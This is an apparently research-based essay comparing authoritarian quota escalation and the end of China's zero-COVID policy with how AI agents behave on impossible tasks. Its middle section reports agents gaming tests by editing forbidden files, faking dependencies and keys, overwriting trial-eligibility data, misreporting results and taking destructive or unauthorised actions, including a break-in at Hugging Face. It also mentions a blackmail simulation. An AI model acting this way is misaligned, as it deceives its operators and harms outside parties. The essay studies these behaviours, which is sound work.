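The protests fit the timing best. On 22 November the government's pandemic task force was still promising not to change the policy. The day after the pledge of 27 November, a commentary in *People's Daily* under the same authoritative pseudonym did not mention zero-COVID. Pei infers from this and two other clues that Xi called an emergency meeting on the 27th and decided there to end the policy. The number of infections can't have changed much overnight, but the protests had just spread across the country. Yanzhong Huang of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Ma that he could think of no reason other than the protests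 for such an abrupt exit.

Pei himself treats the protests as secondary. The crowds were not very large, and the party could have crushed them. He argues that the leaders were already moving towards a gradual exit because the congress was over and the policy was failing, and that the protests made the exit sudden. A health official supports this account, telling Zheng that an earlier plan would have begun reopening after the annual political meetings of March 2023 and finished before September. On this reading, the government was already going to relent because of the policy's costs and the end of the congress, and the protests led it to do so in December.

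The available evidence can't show whether the protests alone, or the failure of the lockdowns alone, would have led leaders to abandon zero-COVID, because infections, lockdowns and protests all increased together in November. The economic and fiscal figures don't answer the question either, since they had been poor for months. Records of the leaders' meetings might help, but the party has not even confirmed that the meeting of 27 November took place.

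In the months before the reversal, frequent compulsory testing showed Beijing how far it was from zero infections much more accurately than Mao had known the size of the harvest, even if some places hid cases. False reports therefore cannot explain most of the escalation in 2022. Fear may explain more of it, since an official who questioned the policy risked his career. The government was also less committed to zero infections than Xi's speeches implied. If it had put that goal above everything else, it would have tried more lockdowns in December, however unlikely they were to work.

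### Deaths after the reopening

Goldberg and colleagues estimate that 97 percent of the population caught the virus in December, and at least 90 percent under less favourable assumptions. The authorities confirmed about 81,000 COVID-19 deaths in hospitals between 9 December and 30 January. That figure excludes deaths at home, and independent estimates are many times higher.

*Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID* (Fung, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the peer-reviewed studies of excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number normally expected. Four of these studies gave national estimates. Jha and colleagues surveyed households about deaths in the family. Raphson and Lipsitch counted obituaries and covered only city dwellers. *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Huang and colleagues) used internet searches for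 mourning and funerals. *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) combined such searches with the obituaries of staff at three universities. *Estimate of COVID-19 Deaths, China, December 2022–February 2023* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2023) instead simulated deaths from COVID-19 alone, based on an official survey of infections.

| Study | What it estimates | Deaths (millions) | Range (millions) |
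|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Excess deaths | 0.71 | not given |
| Raphson and Lipsitch | Excess deaths, cities only | 0.92 | 0.43–1.45 |
| Jha and colleagues | Excess deaths | 1.35 | not given |
| Du and colleagues | COVID-19 deaths | 1.41 | 1.14–1.73 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Excess deaths, age 30 and over | 1.87 | 0.71–4.43 |

Fung and colleagues judged that all four national studies of excess deaths had a high risk of bias. University staff, for example, are older than the general population but also better off. Du and colleagues avoid that problem but depend on fatality rates from elsewhere, and their estimate rises to 2.11 million deaths if overloaded hospitals made the disease deadlier at the peak. Ioannidis and colleagues used fatality rates from Hong Kong and South Korea and projected no more than 249,000.

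The most reliable data come from official death registers in one town and one district of Shanghai, where deaths were 154 and 174 percent higher than expected. Xiao and colleagues estimate that about 1.3 million people over 30 would normally die in December and January, so the 81,000 official hospital deaths would be an increase of only about 6 percent. Shanghai may not be typical, but the gap is so large that the official count very likely missed most of the deaths.

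The toll must be weighed against the lives the policy saved. Huang and colleagues estimate that 1.48 million fewer people died than expected between January 2020 and November 2022. After subtracting the deaths that followed the reopening, they estimate a net saving of 767,000 lives. They warn that their figures are imprecise, but if the estimates are even roughly right, a government that had relented at the first serious outbreak would have given up a reachable goal and lost many lives.

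### What a prepared exit might have changed

Scientists had warned of the danger months earlier. In May 2022, *Modeling transmission of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron in China* (Cai, Deng et al., 2022) projected that an Omicron wave without strict controls would kill about 1.55 million people in six months, and that patients would need almost 16 times as many intensive-care beds as China had. Three-quarters of the deaths would be among unvaccinated people aged 60 or over. Vaccinating every eligible person in that age group would cut deaths by 61 percent, to about 600,000. Giving the best antiviral drug to every patient with symptoms would cut deaths by 89 percent, although no country could expect to reach every patient.

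Wang and colleagues modelled a more attainable combination, in which China matched New Zealand's vaccine coverage and treated 70 percent of high-risk patients with antivirals. They estimated that a wave infecting 60 percent of the population would then kill about 90,000 people, close to the number influenza kills in an ordinary year, instead of 730,000. The actual wave infected far more people, so more would have died even with these measures, but the measures might have prevented a similar proportion of deaths.

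Comparisons between places support the same conclusion. Du and colleagues note that 90 percent of Australians over 60 had received two vaccine doses by March 2022, compared with 49 percent in Hong Kong. During their worst 52 days, Australia had 137 deaths per million people and Hong Kong had 1,166. Du and colleagues estimate about 1,000 per million for mainland China. Vaccine coverage can't explain the whole difference, because the vaccines and the speed of the outbreaks also differed.

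Vaccinating the elderly would not have taken long. About 52 million people over 60 were not fully vaccinated in March 2022. Giving each of them two doses, 104 million in all, would have taken about three weeks at the rate of 5 million a day that Cai and colleagues assumed for boosters, not counting the wait between doses. By November the share of people over 80 with a booster had risen only from 20 to 40 percent, and at least 8 million of them had received no vaccine at all. Many may have been reluctant, and the government might have struggled to persuade them even though it could confine a whole city, but it spent those months testing healthy people every few days.

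An earlier exit would not have been safer by itself. If China had reopened in March 2022 without preparing, even fewer old people would have had boosters, and the death toll could easily have been as high. The spring and summer would have been useful mainly for vaccinating people, stocking medicines and then relaxing the controls in stages, in warmer weather. The government was probably right to end the controls, but it did so at the most dangerous time. By late November the virus was doubling every few days despite the controls, so a slow exit had become much harder to manage.

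Pei attributes the lack of preparation to officials' fear of looking disloyal. While Xi was calling for a struggle against doubters, an official who stocked up on fever medicine, added hospital beds or pressed harder to vaccinate the elderly could seem to expect the policy to fail. After the reopening, the government still declined to approve foreign mRNA vaccines and left Paxlovid, an effective antiviral, out of the national insurance scheme. To prepare in time, the leaders would have had to tell officials in the spring, during the Shanghai lockdown, that zero-COVID might fail and that planning for its failure was part of their job.

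## How current AI agents behave when a task cannot be done

Chinese officials who prepared for zero-COVID to fail risked looking disloyal. AI agents have no careers to protect, and since 2025 researchers have tested whether they report failure more readily. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a command line, and chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. The researchers gave agents tasks that nobody could complete honestly, mostly in software repair and office work. Unlike historians, they could keep the goal fixed while changing the wording of an order or adding a way to report a problem.

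### Why impossible tasks are informative

Somebody has to check an agent's work to know whether it succeeded at an ordinary task, but if the task is impossible, any report of success must be false. If a district has only 80 tonnes of grain and its officials report delivering 100, they must have falsified the figure. Similarly, an agent that passes a test no correct program can pass must have broken a rule or faked the result.

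An agent that fails an impossible task may have stopped and reported the problem, tried unsuccessfully to cheat, or run out of time while still trying. The share of impossible tasks that an agent passes is therefore a minimum estimate of how often it tries to cheat.

An agent that cannot complete its task can stop and report this. It can fake success, as Chinese officials did when they exaggerated the harvests of 1958. It can also break a rule set by its operators, or threaten or harm someone who stands in its way. These behaviours can overlap. For example, an agent that edits a forbidden file to make a test pass both breaks a rule and fakes success. In a government, the behaviours would have very different effects, and only threatening or harming people resembles a raid on a farmer's house.

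### Faking success in software tasks

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tests AI agents on coding tasks that have been made impossible. The tasks come from two established collections, LiveCodeBench (short programming problems) and SWE-bench (bugs in large software projects), which both use automatic tests to check the work. The researchers had an AI model alter the tests so that they contradicted the written instructions, for example by requiring the answer 3 where the correct answer was 2. In a second version, the tests contradicted one another. The agents could open and change the test files, but they were told to leave the files alone and to stop and explain any flawed test. They could submit up to ten attempts.

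The researchers tested eight models from 2025. The strongest, OpenAI's GPT-5, passed 76 percent of the impossible SWE-bench tasks when one expected answer was wrong, and 54 percent when the tests contradicted one another. It passed only 2.9 percent of the short problems with one wrong expected answer. Anthropic's Claude models mostly cheated by editing the tests, which was forbidden. OpenAI's models used more varied methods, including programs that faked the result without editing the tests, by recognising a particular test and returning the expected answer.

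More capable models generally cheated more, which is some evidence against the hope that a capable system would work out what a quota was for and settle for less. But the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7, so training probably matters as well as capability.

*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) describes agents that had to set up software requiring a package they could not legitimately obtain, in one case because it was on a company's private server. The tests could pass only if an agent wrote an imitation of the package or tampered with the tests. The agent system SetupX, running the model Qwen3.5-Plus, got the tests to pass in all 16 runs without a rule against imitations and in 15 of 24 runs with an explicit ban in its instructions. Sometimes the agent mentioned the ban and then gave a reason why it did not apply. In one run it described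 its imitation as "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround".

SetupX used honest methods when they were available. Matter removed components from three other projects that the agent could recover from public sources, and it recovered all three correctly. In a fourth project, the agent needed a secret key. It searched for the key and tried to guess it, and when both failed, it invented one and changed the test to accept it. The official who searches the barns before he takes the seed grain also turns to worse methods after better ones fail.

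Matter counted every run that passed the tests as cheating, including any in which an agent built an imitation and openly said so. A disclosed imitation might be a reasonable stopgap where no rule forbade it. But SetupX and a similar system, Repo2Run, mostly recorded such runs as successes, so an operator who relied on their reports would not have learned that anything was missing.

### Breaking rules to reach a target

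*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) puts agents in a position closer to that of an official with a quota. It describes 40 scenarios in which an agent has a performance target and must also follow ethical, legal or safety rules. In one, the agent recruits patients for a clinical trial and must invite at least 50 eligible people a day. The database holds 55 patients, but only 30 qualify. The other 25 have a laboratory result of 10.5, just above the limit of 10. An agent running MiniMax-M2.7 decided, without evidence, that these results might be data-entry errors and overwrote all 25.

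Each scenario has two versions with the same files, tools and rules. In the Mandated version, the instructions require the agent to ensure a particular outcome, such as the 50 invitations. In the Incentivized version, they only state what depends on the outcome, such as that a pass from a checking program means a good chance of acceptance. An agent that breaks a rule only in the Mandated version may be giving a direct order too much weight, while one that breaks a rule in the Incentivized version does so for a result nobody ordered it to achieve.

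In a 2026 revision of the benchmark, a panel of AI judges scored 12 models. The share of runs with an intentional violation ranged from 0.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 percent for xAI's Grok 4.20, and it was at least 25 percent for nine models. Opus 4.7's result comes from 80 runs, and Li and colleagues calculate that the model might still fail in almost 9 percent of such scenarios.

The direct order made little difference. Across the 473 pairs where both versions produced a valid run, the reported figures imply violations in 34 percent of Mandated runs and 29 percent of Incentivized ones. The setting mattered much more in at least one comparison. Agents preparing a journal article manipulated the data in 67 percent of runs, while agents doing nearly the same analysis for a grant renewal did so in less than 5 percent.

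When the researchers later asked each model to judge its own runs, seven of the eleven models with any violations rated at least 82 percent of those violations unethical. This makes it unlikely that the models broke the rules out of ignorance, though it doesn't prove that they weighed the ethics at the time.

Newer models did not reliably have lower violation rates. The rate rose from 6.3 percent for GPT-5.1 to 21.2 percent for GPT-5.5, and from 40 percent for Grok 4.1 to 62.8 percent for Grok 4.20. In the other seven families that Li and colleagues compared, the changes were small enough to be due to chance.

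The overall rates measure how agents behave under pressure more than how they behave when a task cannot be done. The recruitment target clearly cannot be met honestly, but if an agent broke a rule to reach a target it could have met honestly, that would show only that it took a shortcut.

### Permission, punishment and example

*The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) examined what else might lead an agent to break a rule. Three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, worked on seven repair tasks from ImpossibleBench. Each task contained a real bug and a contradictory test that the agents were told not to change. Every agent learned at the start that no proper repair could satisfy the test, and that changing the test would produce a pass.

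Some agents received no further information. Others were told that another agent had altered the test without penalty, and others that an agent had done so but the change was reversed as a violation. The rest received a forged message in which a human superior appeared to authorise the change.

Agents altered the test in three of the 202 valid runs in the main comparison, all among the 52 runs with the forged message. GPT-5.6 Sol did it twice, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did it once and undid the change on its next turn. No agent altered the test in the other 150 runs, whatever it had heard about other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol made both of its edits with a full set of programming tools. With tools that made editing more laborious, it considered the change in one of seven runs and never made it.

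Each combination of model and condition had only two to seven runs. Most of the agents also had stricter instructions than in the original experiment, and they did not have to discover the contradiction for themselves. The low rate might not hold for an agent that finds out halfway through a job that it cannot meet its target.

The experiment provides little evidence about the effects of fear. Soviet and Chinese officials risked punishment for missing a quota, whereas the other agent's change was reversed because it had broken a rule. The experiment also could not show whether a warning reduces misconduct, because no agent altered the test even when it had not been told about other agents.

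The forged message is more relevant to governments. Claude Fable 5.1 rejected it in every run because it did not come from a source with the authority to lift the restriction. A genuine order from a minister would pass that check. Zhang deliberately tested only a false permission, so the results don't show whether the model would act on a real one.

Zhang also put agents in teams of three with a shared message board. The agents usually checked a teammate's claim against the code before acting on it, whereas officials in a frightened bureaucracy fail to check harvest figures before acting on them. Teams of three different models identified the contradiction in 19 of 21 runs, compared with 14 of 21 for teams of only GPT-5.6 Sol.

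### Agents that simply carry on

Some agents escalate to more drastic methods instead of reporting the problem or faking a result. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models that operate a desktop computer as a person would. Thirty of the 90 tasks had contradictory or infeasible goals. One was to create a 20,000-gigabyte partition, a reserved section of a disk, on a 54-gigabyte disk. When the ordinary settings program did not work, agents turned to more powerful system commands and sometimes damaged the simulated computer so badly that it would no longer start. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that the request was "both unsafe and unrealistic" but went ahead because the user had asked for it.

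On these 30 tasks, the models showed an intention to press on blindly in an average of 87.4 percent of cases. They carried it out in only 28.9 percent, partly because nearly half of the tasks were impossible. Shayegani and colleagues had refined the tasks until they reliably produced this behaviour, so the figures do not measure how common it is in everyday use.

Older models often invented what they needed when a task could not be done. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) froze tasks at a point where the agent could see that the goal was unachievable and asked models for the next step. Among the models with complete results, 41 to 65 percent of responses relied on something made up, such as a button that was not on the screen.

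### What makes agents stop and report

Instructions can greatly affect how often agents cheat. GPT-5 cheated on 92 percent of the short problems with contradictory tests when given a loose instruction, but on only 1 percent when Zhong and colleagues told it to stop and explain any flawed test. On the larger projects, a similar change reduced cheating only from 66 to 54 percent. The researchers then let agents hand a faulty task to a human, which ended the run, and GPT-5's rate fell to 9 percent. This option made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

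Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested agents on nine solvable problems with faulty checking programs or test data. An "escalation channel" here is a tool for reporting a problem to an independent authority, almost the opposite of what escalation means for grain quotas. Eight models cheated in 23.6 percent of runs on average, which is too high for models in general because Gomez had excluded six others that rarely cheated in a first trial. A reporting tool alone reduced the rate to 15.0 percent, and a written policy against cheating alone reduced it to 9.7 percent. With both, the rate was 5.3 percent, and six of the eight models never cheated. The agents still solved about half of the problems, so they do not seem to have used the tool as an excuse to give up.

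Matter tried the same tool on the missing-package tasks, using a simpler agent system and two models. Neither model ever used the tool when it was the only change. The agents did much better when the policy also explicitly prohibited building a replacement for the missing package. Qwen3.5-Plus also needed a clear way to end the run. When its instructions told it to stop and explain the problem but it had no reporting tool, it cheated in only 3 of 16 runs, but in the other 13 it kept working until the 60-step limit. When it could file a report that ended the run, it never cheated, and it reported failure in 15 of 16 runs.

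| Change | Agents and tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to stop and explain | GPT-5, short problems (Zhong and colleagues) | 92% | 1% |
| Instruction to stop and explain | GPT-5, large projects (Zhong and colleagues) | 66% | 54% |
| Option to hand the task to a human | GPT-5, large projects (Zhong and colleagues) | 54% | 9% |
| Reporting tool and policy | Eight models, faulty checkers (Gomez) | 23.6% | 5.3% |
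| Reporting tool and policy naming the conduct | Qwen3.5-Plus, missing package (Matter) | 16 of 16 runs | 2 of 16 runs |
| Direct ban and a report that ends the run | Qwen3.5-Plus, missing package (Matter) | 16 of 16 runs | 0 of 16 runs |

These measures did not make the agents give up too easily. Matter included a project that agents could set up honestly, and they did so under every condition and never reported it as impossible.

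Instructions that press the agent to succeed can cancel the benefit of these measures. Repo2Run normally reminds its agent after every step to get the tests to pass. Matter kept Repo2Run's existing prompt and added the measures that had worked best, but the agent still cheated in all 16 runs. It stopped cheating only after Matter had changed the way it called its tools, replaced the prompt with one that put less emphasis on passing, and removed the reminder. The experiment can't separate the effects of the last two changes.

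Agents also report more honestly when they can tell that something has failed. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents whose tools failed made up a result, or a reason for not giving one, in 10 to 25 percent of cases. Adding one sentence that named failure as a possible outcome reduced this rate about tenfold. When the input plainly stated that the tool had failed, the agents reported the failure.

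GPT-5 cheated on 92 percent of the impossible tests under one set of instructions but on only 1 percent of equally impossible tests under stricter wording, which counts against the idea that an impossible goal is enough to produce misconduct. One objection is that the stricter wording also changed the goal, since an agent told to explain a flawed test can do its whole job without passing it. The equivalent for a government would be to tell officials that truthfully reporting a poor harvest fulfils their duty as fully as delivering crops does.

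### The Hugging Face break-in and actions against people

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents caused damage outside a test when they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a major AI platform, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. Matter mentions the incident as a case of agents given tasks that were impossible under their configuration. According to Gomez, who draws on reports by OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators, the agents looked for ways around the faulty tasks instead of reporting them. The evaluation included 198 tasks that no model had solved before, which accounted for 22 percent of all tasks but 93 percent of what the agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task may still be possible, so these figures do not show how much effort went into impossible ones.

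According to Gomez, OpenAI's review listed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among four patterns that contributed. The company proposed rewarding agents during training when they identify a broken task and stop safely. It also concluded that if its monitoring had been running on those evaluations, it would have caught the activity more than a day before the break-in.

The agents went further here than in any of the experiments on impossible tasks, because they harmed an organisation outside the evaluation. But they attacked computer systems, and Gomez describes no attempt to threaten or coerce a person.

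The experiments barely test whether agents will act against people when they cannot reach a target, because most give the agent nobody to act against. The experiment in which the agent overwrote laboratory results comes closest, since in a real trial it would have invited 25 patients who did not qualify. Gomez also cites her earlier experiment, which put ten models in a fictional blackmail scenario. They took a harmful action in 38.73 percent of runs, and in 1.21 percent when they had a channel for reporting their concerns. Some models will therefore act against a person in a simulation, but this experiment did not test whether an unreachable target leads them to do so.

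### From software to people

The finding most applicable to politics is that an agent can fake success or break an explicit rule even when it has accurate information and no career to protect. This is hard to explain if escalation has purely institutional causes. Defenders of that explanation can reply that developers often reward models in training for passing tests, which may teach them to aim for a pass much as a bonus teaches a factory manager to aim for a fulfilled plan. None of these experiments separates the effect of the goal from the effect of such training.

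Other findings apply less well to political goals because the agents in most of these experiments had, or could have found, proof that their task was impossible. An agent that suspected villagers of hiding grain would have more reason to keep looking, so the experiments may understate how long it would persist. They may also overstate how far it would go, since a model that tampers with a test file might still refuse to take a family's food. The experiments do not show which error is larger.

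A perfect record of obeying rules in software tests would not show that an agent would refuse to empty houses on a government's orders, because an agent that did so would be following its rules. In the experiments, the operators forbid the shortcut and want to hear about the problem, whereas in the grain campaigns the state ordered the searches and punished officials who held back. Letting agents hand a broken task to a human worked well in the experiments, but it requires a person who is willing to accept it, and Kaganovich would not accept even 85 percent of a quota.

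Falsified records are the danger the experiments support most directly. Suppose an AI enforcer collects 80 tonnes and reports 100. The growers may be better off that year than if the enforcer had kept searching, but the government will have the false figures it had hoped to avoid by replacing its officials.

A closer test would give an agent a grain quota to collect from simulated villagers, who could hide grain or go hungry. After the agent reported that the barns were empty, it would receive a real order to continue. Researchers could vary the order and the penalty for falling short separately, and count both how often the agent cheated and how many villagers went hungry.

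## Whether AI would remove the pressures that made officials relent

An AI enforcer that carries on for as long as its orders stand will stop if the government changes them. In all three historical cases the government did eventually change its orders, usually late and under pressure. The pressure took five forms:

- Enforcers refused to carry out orders or did so half-heartedly, as many of the Chinese cadres labelled rightists in 1959–60 apparently did.
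- The state lost revenue and labour, as it did when hungry peasants could no longer farm properly.
- People rebelled or protested in large numbers.
- Other members of the elite argued for a change of course.
- Unwelcome information reached the top, such as the report on Xinyang that Mao received in October 1960.

None of these pressures was reliable. Mao purged the colleague who criticised him, and Stalin dismissed many warnings as excuses. But without any such pressure, a government would have had little reason to relent.

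### Enforcers who refuse or shirk

Even dictators have always relied on soldiers to use force, civil servants to run the state and workers to keep the economy going. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could end this dependence. If AI systems loyal only to a dictator did all this work, he would no longer need anyone's cooperation. People's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders, which the researchers consider a crucial check on power throughout history, would no longer constrain him. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar point about repression, writing that humans "often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be" (quoted in Truex, *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*).

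Davidson and his co-authors were writing about coups, in which a small group seizes power. A government enforcing a quota already holds power, but their argument seems to extend to it. The government needs searchers who are willing to take the food families have stored for the winter, and some of them will leave a sack behind or warn a cousin the night before, which robots under one person's command would not do.

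Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI systems to follow the law, so that they would refuse to help seize power illegally. This safeguard against coups would work poorly against harsh enforcement, because a government can make such enforcement legal, as Stalin's did with its decree on stealing grain. An AI that scrupulously obeyed the law would then help enforce the quota. A more speculative proposal, that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, would still protect the growers from being shot, but robots could take all their grain without firing.

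All this assumes AI far beyond today's, including robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual workers. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) argues that without such robots, AI lets rulers watch people as never before, but they still need other people to carry out coercion, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey. For example, if a system correctly identifies twelve houses with hidden grain, somebody still has to go there and take it.

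Rulers can also use AI to watch the enforcers. Maria Nagawa warns in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (2026) that autocrats will use AI to root out bureaucrats who deliberately work slowly, leak or refuse to cooperate. China has tried something similar against corruption. Its Zero Trust system compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism, according to the political scientist Seva Gunitsky in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026). Local governments began to roll the system back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. Officials who can get a monitoring system withdrawn still have some power to resist orders, though they might have less success against a ruler who cared about his goal as much as Stalin cared about grain.

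The period in which AI monitors human enforcers could be especially bad for the growers. An official who knows that a camera records every search can't quietly leave a family its food. He has the same fear for his career that made officials harsh in the grain campaigns, but fewer chances to be lenient unnoticed.

Governments already plan to replace officials with AI as well as watch them. Gunitsky reports that Russia's digital development minister thought AI could replace half of the country's officials, and that the United Arab Emirates wants AI agents to take over half of its federal government operations within two years. Because these plans concern administration, they could remove the clerk who delays a seizure order but not the searcher who has to carry it out.

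### Lost revenue and labour

Escalation also damages the economy that the state depends on. Davidson and colleagues compare the likely effect of AI with the "resource curse", in which governments funded by oil or minerals tend to become less accountable because they don't need to tax their citizens. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would lose little money when its people became poorer. It could also defeat a strike by giving the strikers' jobs to machines.

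Automation would affect grain quotas and the goal of zero infections differently. If machines grew the grain, a famine that left peasants too weak to farm would not stop the work, but villagers would have no grain to hand over, so their quota would disappear. They would then be in danger because the state would no longer have an economic reason to keep them fed. The goal of zero infections would survive automation because it applies to people whether or not they work. Factories could keep running while everyone stayed locked at home, so the government could continue a lockdown for years with much less damage to its finances.

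The rulers of every large economy still depend on a productive population. In *Unpacking the Rise of 'Smart Authoritarianism' in China*, the political scientist Jennifer Lind describes to Hendrix (2026) a strategy she calls smart authoritarianism, in which rulers try to keep political control while limiting the economic damage from repression. They would not need this strategy if they could do without a productive population.

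Repression also costs money. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, a Carnegie Endowment essay, Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator Law (2026) writes that it is unclear whether AI has made controlling the population much cheaper. Law cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent 1,332 billion yuan on "stability maintenance" in 2019, compared with an official military budget of 1,190 billion. The figure is too old to show the effect of recent AI, but it shows how much a government could save if machines did the work.

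### Revolt and the problem of false alarms

Surveillance can prevent a revolt by making people afraid to start one, and a state that can identify people after they protest has less need to keep police on the streets. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* (2026) describes a 15-year-old Russian girl who wrote the name of the opposition politician Navalny at a bus stop in a district that anti-extremism officers were monitoring. Four months later, she was given 70 hours of compulsory labour.

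Evidence about AI's overall effect on dissent is mixed. Matthew Tokson, writing in Lawfare, says that AI surveillance and policing appear to be effective at suppressing unrest. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, point out that recorded incidents of dissent in China have kept rising as digital control has deepened. They accept that there might have been even more dissent without it, so both claims could be true. Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, argue that AI also gives people new ways to organise and expose corruption.

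*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) makes the most detailed case against the idea of perfect control. A system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold, the level of suspicion at which the police act. Lowering the threshold helps the police catch more opponents but also leads them to harass more innocent people, who may turn against the state. The paper calls this the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

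In one example, a system that is 99 percent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. If it is right about 99 percent of the threats and 99 percent of everyone else, it will usually catch all ten threats. But it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flag in a thousand will be correct.

Suppose a higher threshold reduces the false alarms to 1,000 but catches only six of the ten threats. The ruler then spares 9,000 innocent people and misses about four more threats. He should prefer the lower threshold only if he would rather harass about 2,300 innocent people than miss one threat. A ruler who puts his own security above everything will accept that trade or a much worse one.

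A system that was 99.99 percent accurate would flag only about 100 innocent people, and the police could easily check them all, so Anastasopoulos and Lian overstate slightly when they say that no amount of computing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. Their better argument is that such accuracy is hard to reach when people adapt. Protesters wear masks, use coded language and leave their phones at home, so a system trained on their past behaviour makes more mistakes.

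The arithmetic also changes when the state looks for hidden grain, because hiding grain can be far more common than plotting against the government. The table applies the same 99 percent accuracy to a million households.

| Households hiding grain | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 198,000 | 8,000 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
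| 10 | about 10 | about 10,000 | 0.1% |

At the start of a campaign, many households have grain to hide, and the searches mostly find it. As officials take the grain, fewer households have any left, and the same system increasingly sends officials to families with nothing. False alarms are therefore most common when the quota has become impossible to fill. A government that counted the searches that found nothing would have good evidence that it had reached this point, and could use it to decide to stop. But a government with an absolute quota would keep searching for as long as it had people to do it.

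Fear of surveillance may also give a ruler less security than he thinks. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that people who pretend to be loyal hide their anger from him, and that their fear can quickly turn into open anger once they see the system fail. They see the end of zero-COVID as a case of a regime tightening control too far and then abruptly loosening it, although failing containment and the expense of the controls also help explain that reversal. In Iran, cameras that used AI to detect women without headscarves did not prevent huge protests in January 2026, but the protests did not make the regime relent. It survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people.

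### Rivals within the elite

A ruler's colleagues can urge him to stop, and may replace him if he doesn't. Dictators have often protected themselves by appointing loyal but mediocre people, and governed badly as a result. Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that AI offers rulers a capable state without capable subordinates who might betray them, but makes them depend on the engineers who maintain the AI. Engineers could delay an alert or change which threats the system reports, and the ruler would probably not understand their work well enough to notice. After IT specialists began to leave Russia in 2022, the government deferred their conscription, subsidised their mortgages and exempted their firms from taxes.

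Most autocracies would also have to rent their most advanced AI from abroad. In June 2026 an American export-control order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut them off for everyone until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month. A foreign supplier could similarly cut off a state that was starving its villages.

But engineers and suppliers have no particular reason to protect the growers, whereas the regional leaders who reportedly asked the party to reconsider zero-COVID had local economies to worry about. An engineer who wants to bring the ruler down might be as likely to hide a famine from him as to report it, and a supplier might be content as long as the government paid. With AI, a ruler may therefore face new rivals but still have no one pressing him for a smaller quota.

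Davidson and colleagues share the concern about people who build AI because they think the head of an AI company could make systems secretly loyal to himself and become a very dangerous rival to a ruler. They also expect that AI will eventually do the work of AI researchers. If it could also maintain itself, a ruler might no longer need the engineers. Gunitsky thinks this is unlikely in the foreseeable future, although he mentions a prominent researcher who expected it soon.

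Control of automated force is already a sensitive question in the Chinese army. By January 2026, five of the six men Xi had appointed in 2022 to the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, had lost their places. War on the Rocks' *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026) attributes both these purges and the army's adoption of AI to Xi's distrust of his commanders. The army's newspaper insisted on the human commander's final authority over AI in 45 articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025. Its overall coverage of AI grew more slowly, from 967 articles to 2,513. Newspaper articles can't show how the army would use AI, but they suggest that it does not yet accept replacing its officers.

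### Information that reaches the top

An AI enforcer with no career to protect might give leaders the figures that frightened officials withheld, though only if it had good data. That would make this pressure stronger.

People who fear the state also deprive its AI of useful data. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in an abstract that Marginal Revolution reposted in *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). Using Chinese censorship data, he found that AI censored less accurately where there had already been more censorship and repression. Its accuracy fell further in crises, when people started to say what they really thought. Molly Roberts, who studies Chinese censorship, told Truex that when people censor themselves, the system has few sensitive posts to learn from, so it fails to recognise such posts when they suddenly appear.

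Yang found that more data did not easily solve the problem. Law concludes that governments could only partly fill the gap with posts from foreign platforms, because people inside China use different slang and coded references. Chinese platforms therefore still have human censors judge ambiguous cases. AI can be very effective when the target is known. After a microphone caught Xi and the Russian president Vladimir Putin discussing immortality in September 2025, a user of the messaging app WeChat reported that his joke about it had disappeared from his phone and never reached his colleague.

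Unlike a censor, who has to work out what people mean, a grain official has to find out how much grain there is. Governments can measure some physical facts like this without relying on anybody's honesty. Satellites can estimate the size of a crop, and compulsory tests gave the Chinese government a fairly good picture of infections in 2022. AI might therefore have shown Mao that the 1959 harvest was smaller than reported, but it would have had much more trouble finding out how much grain each family had hidden.

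Officials can also distort the data before they reach an AI. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect local authorities to suppress alerts when leaders demand stability and to exaggerate threats when leaders demand vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance systems have a reason to overstate the systems' reliability. Leaders may trust a false figure more because it came from a computer, in which case AI would make them slower to relent.

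### What would settle the disagreement

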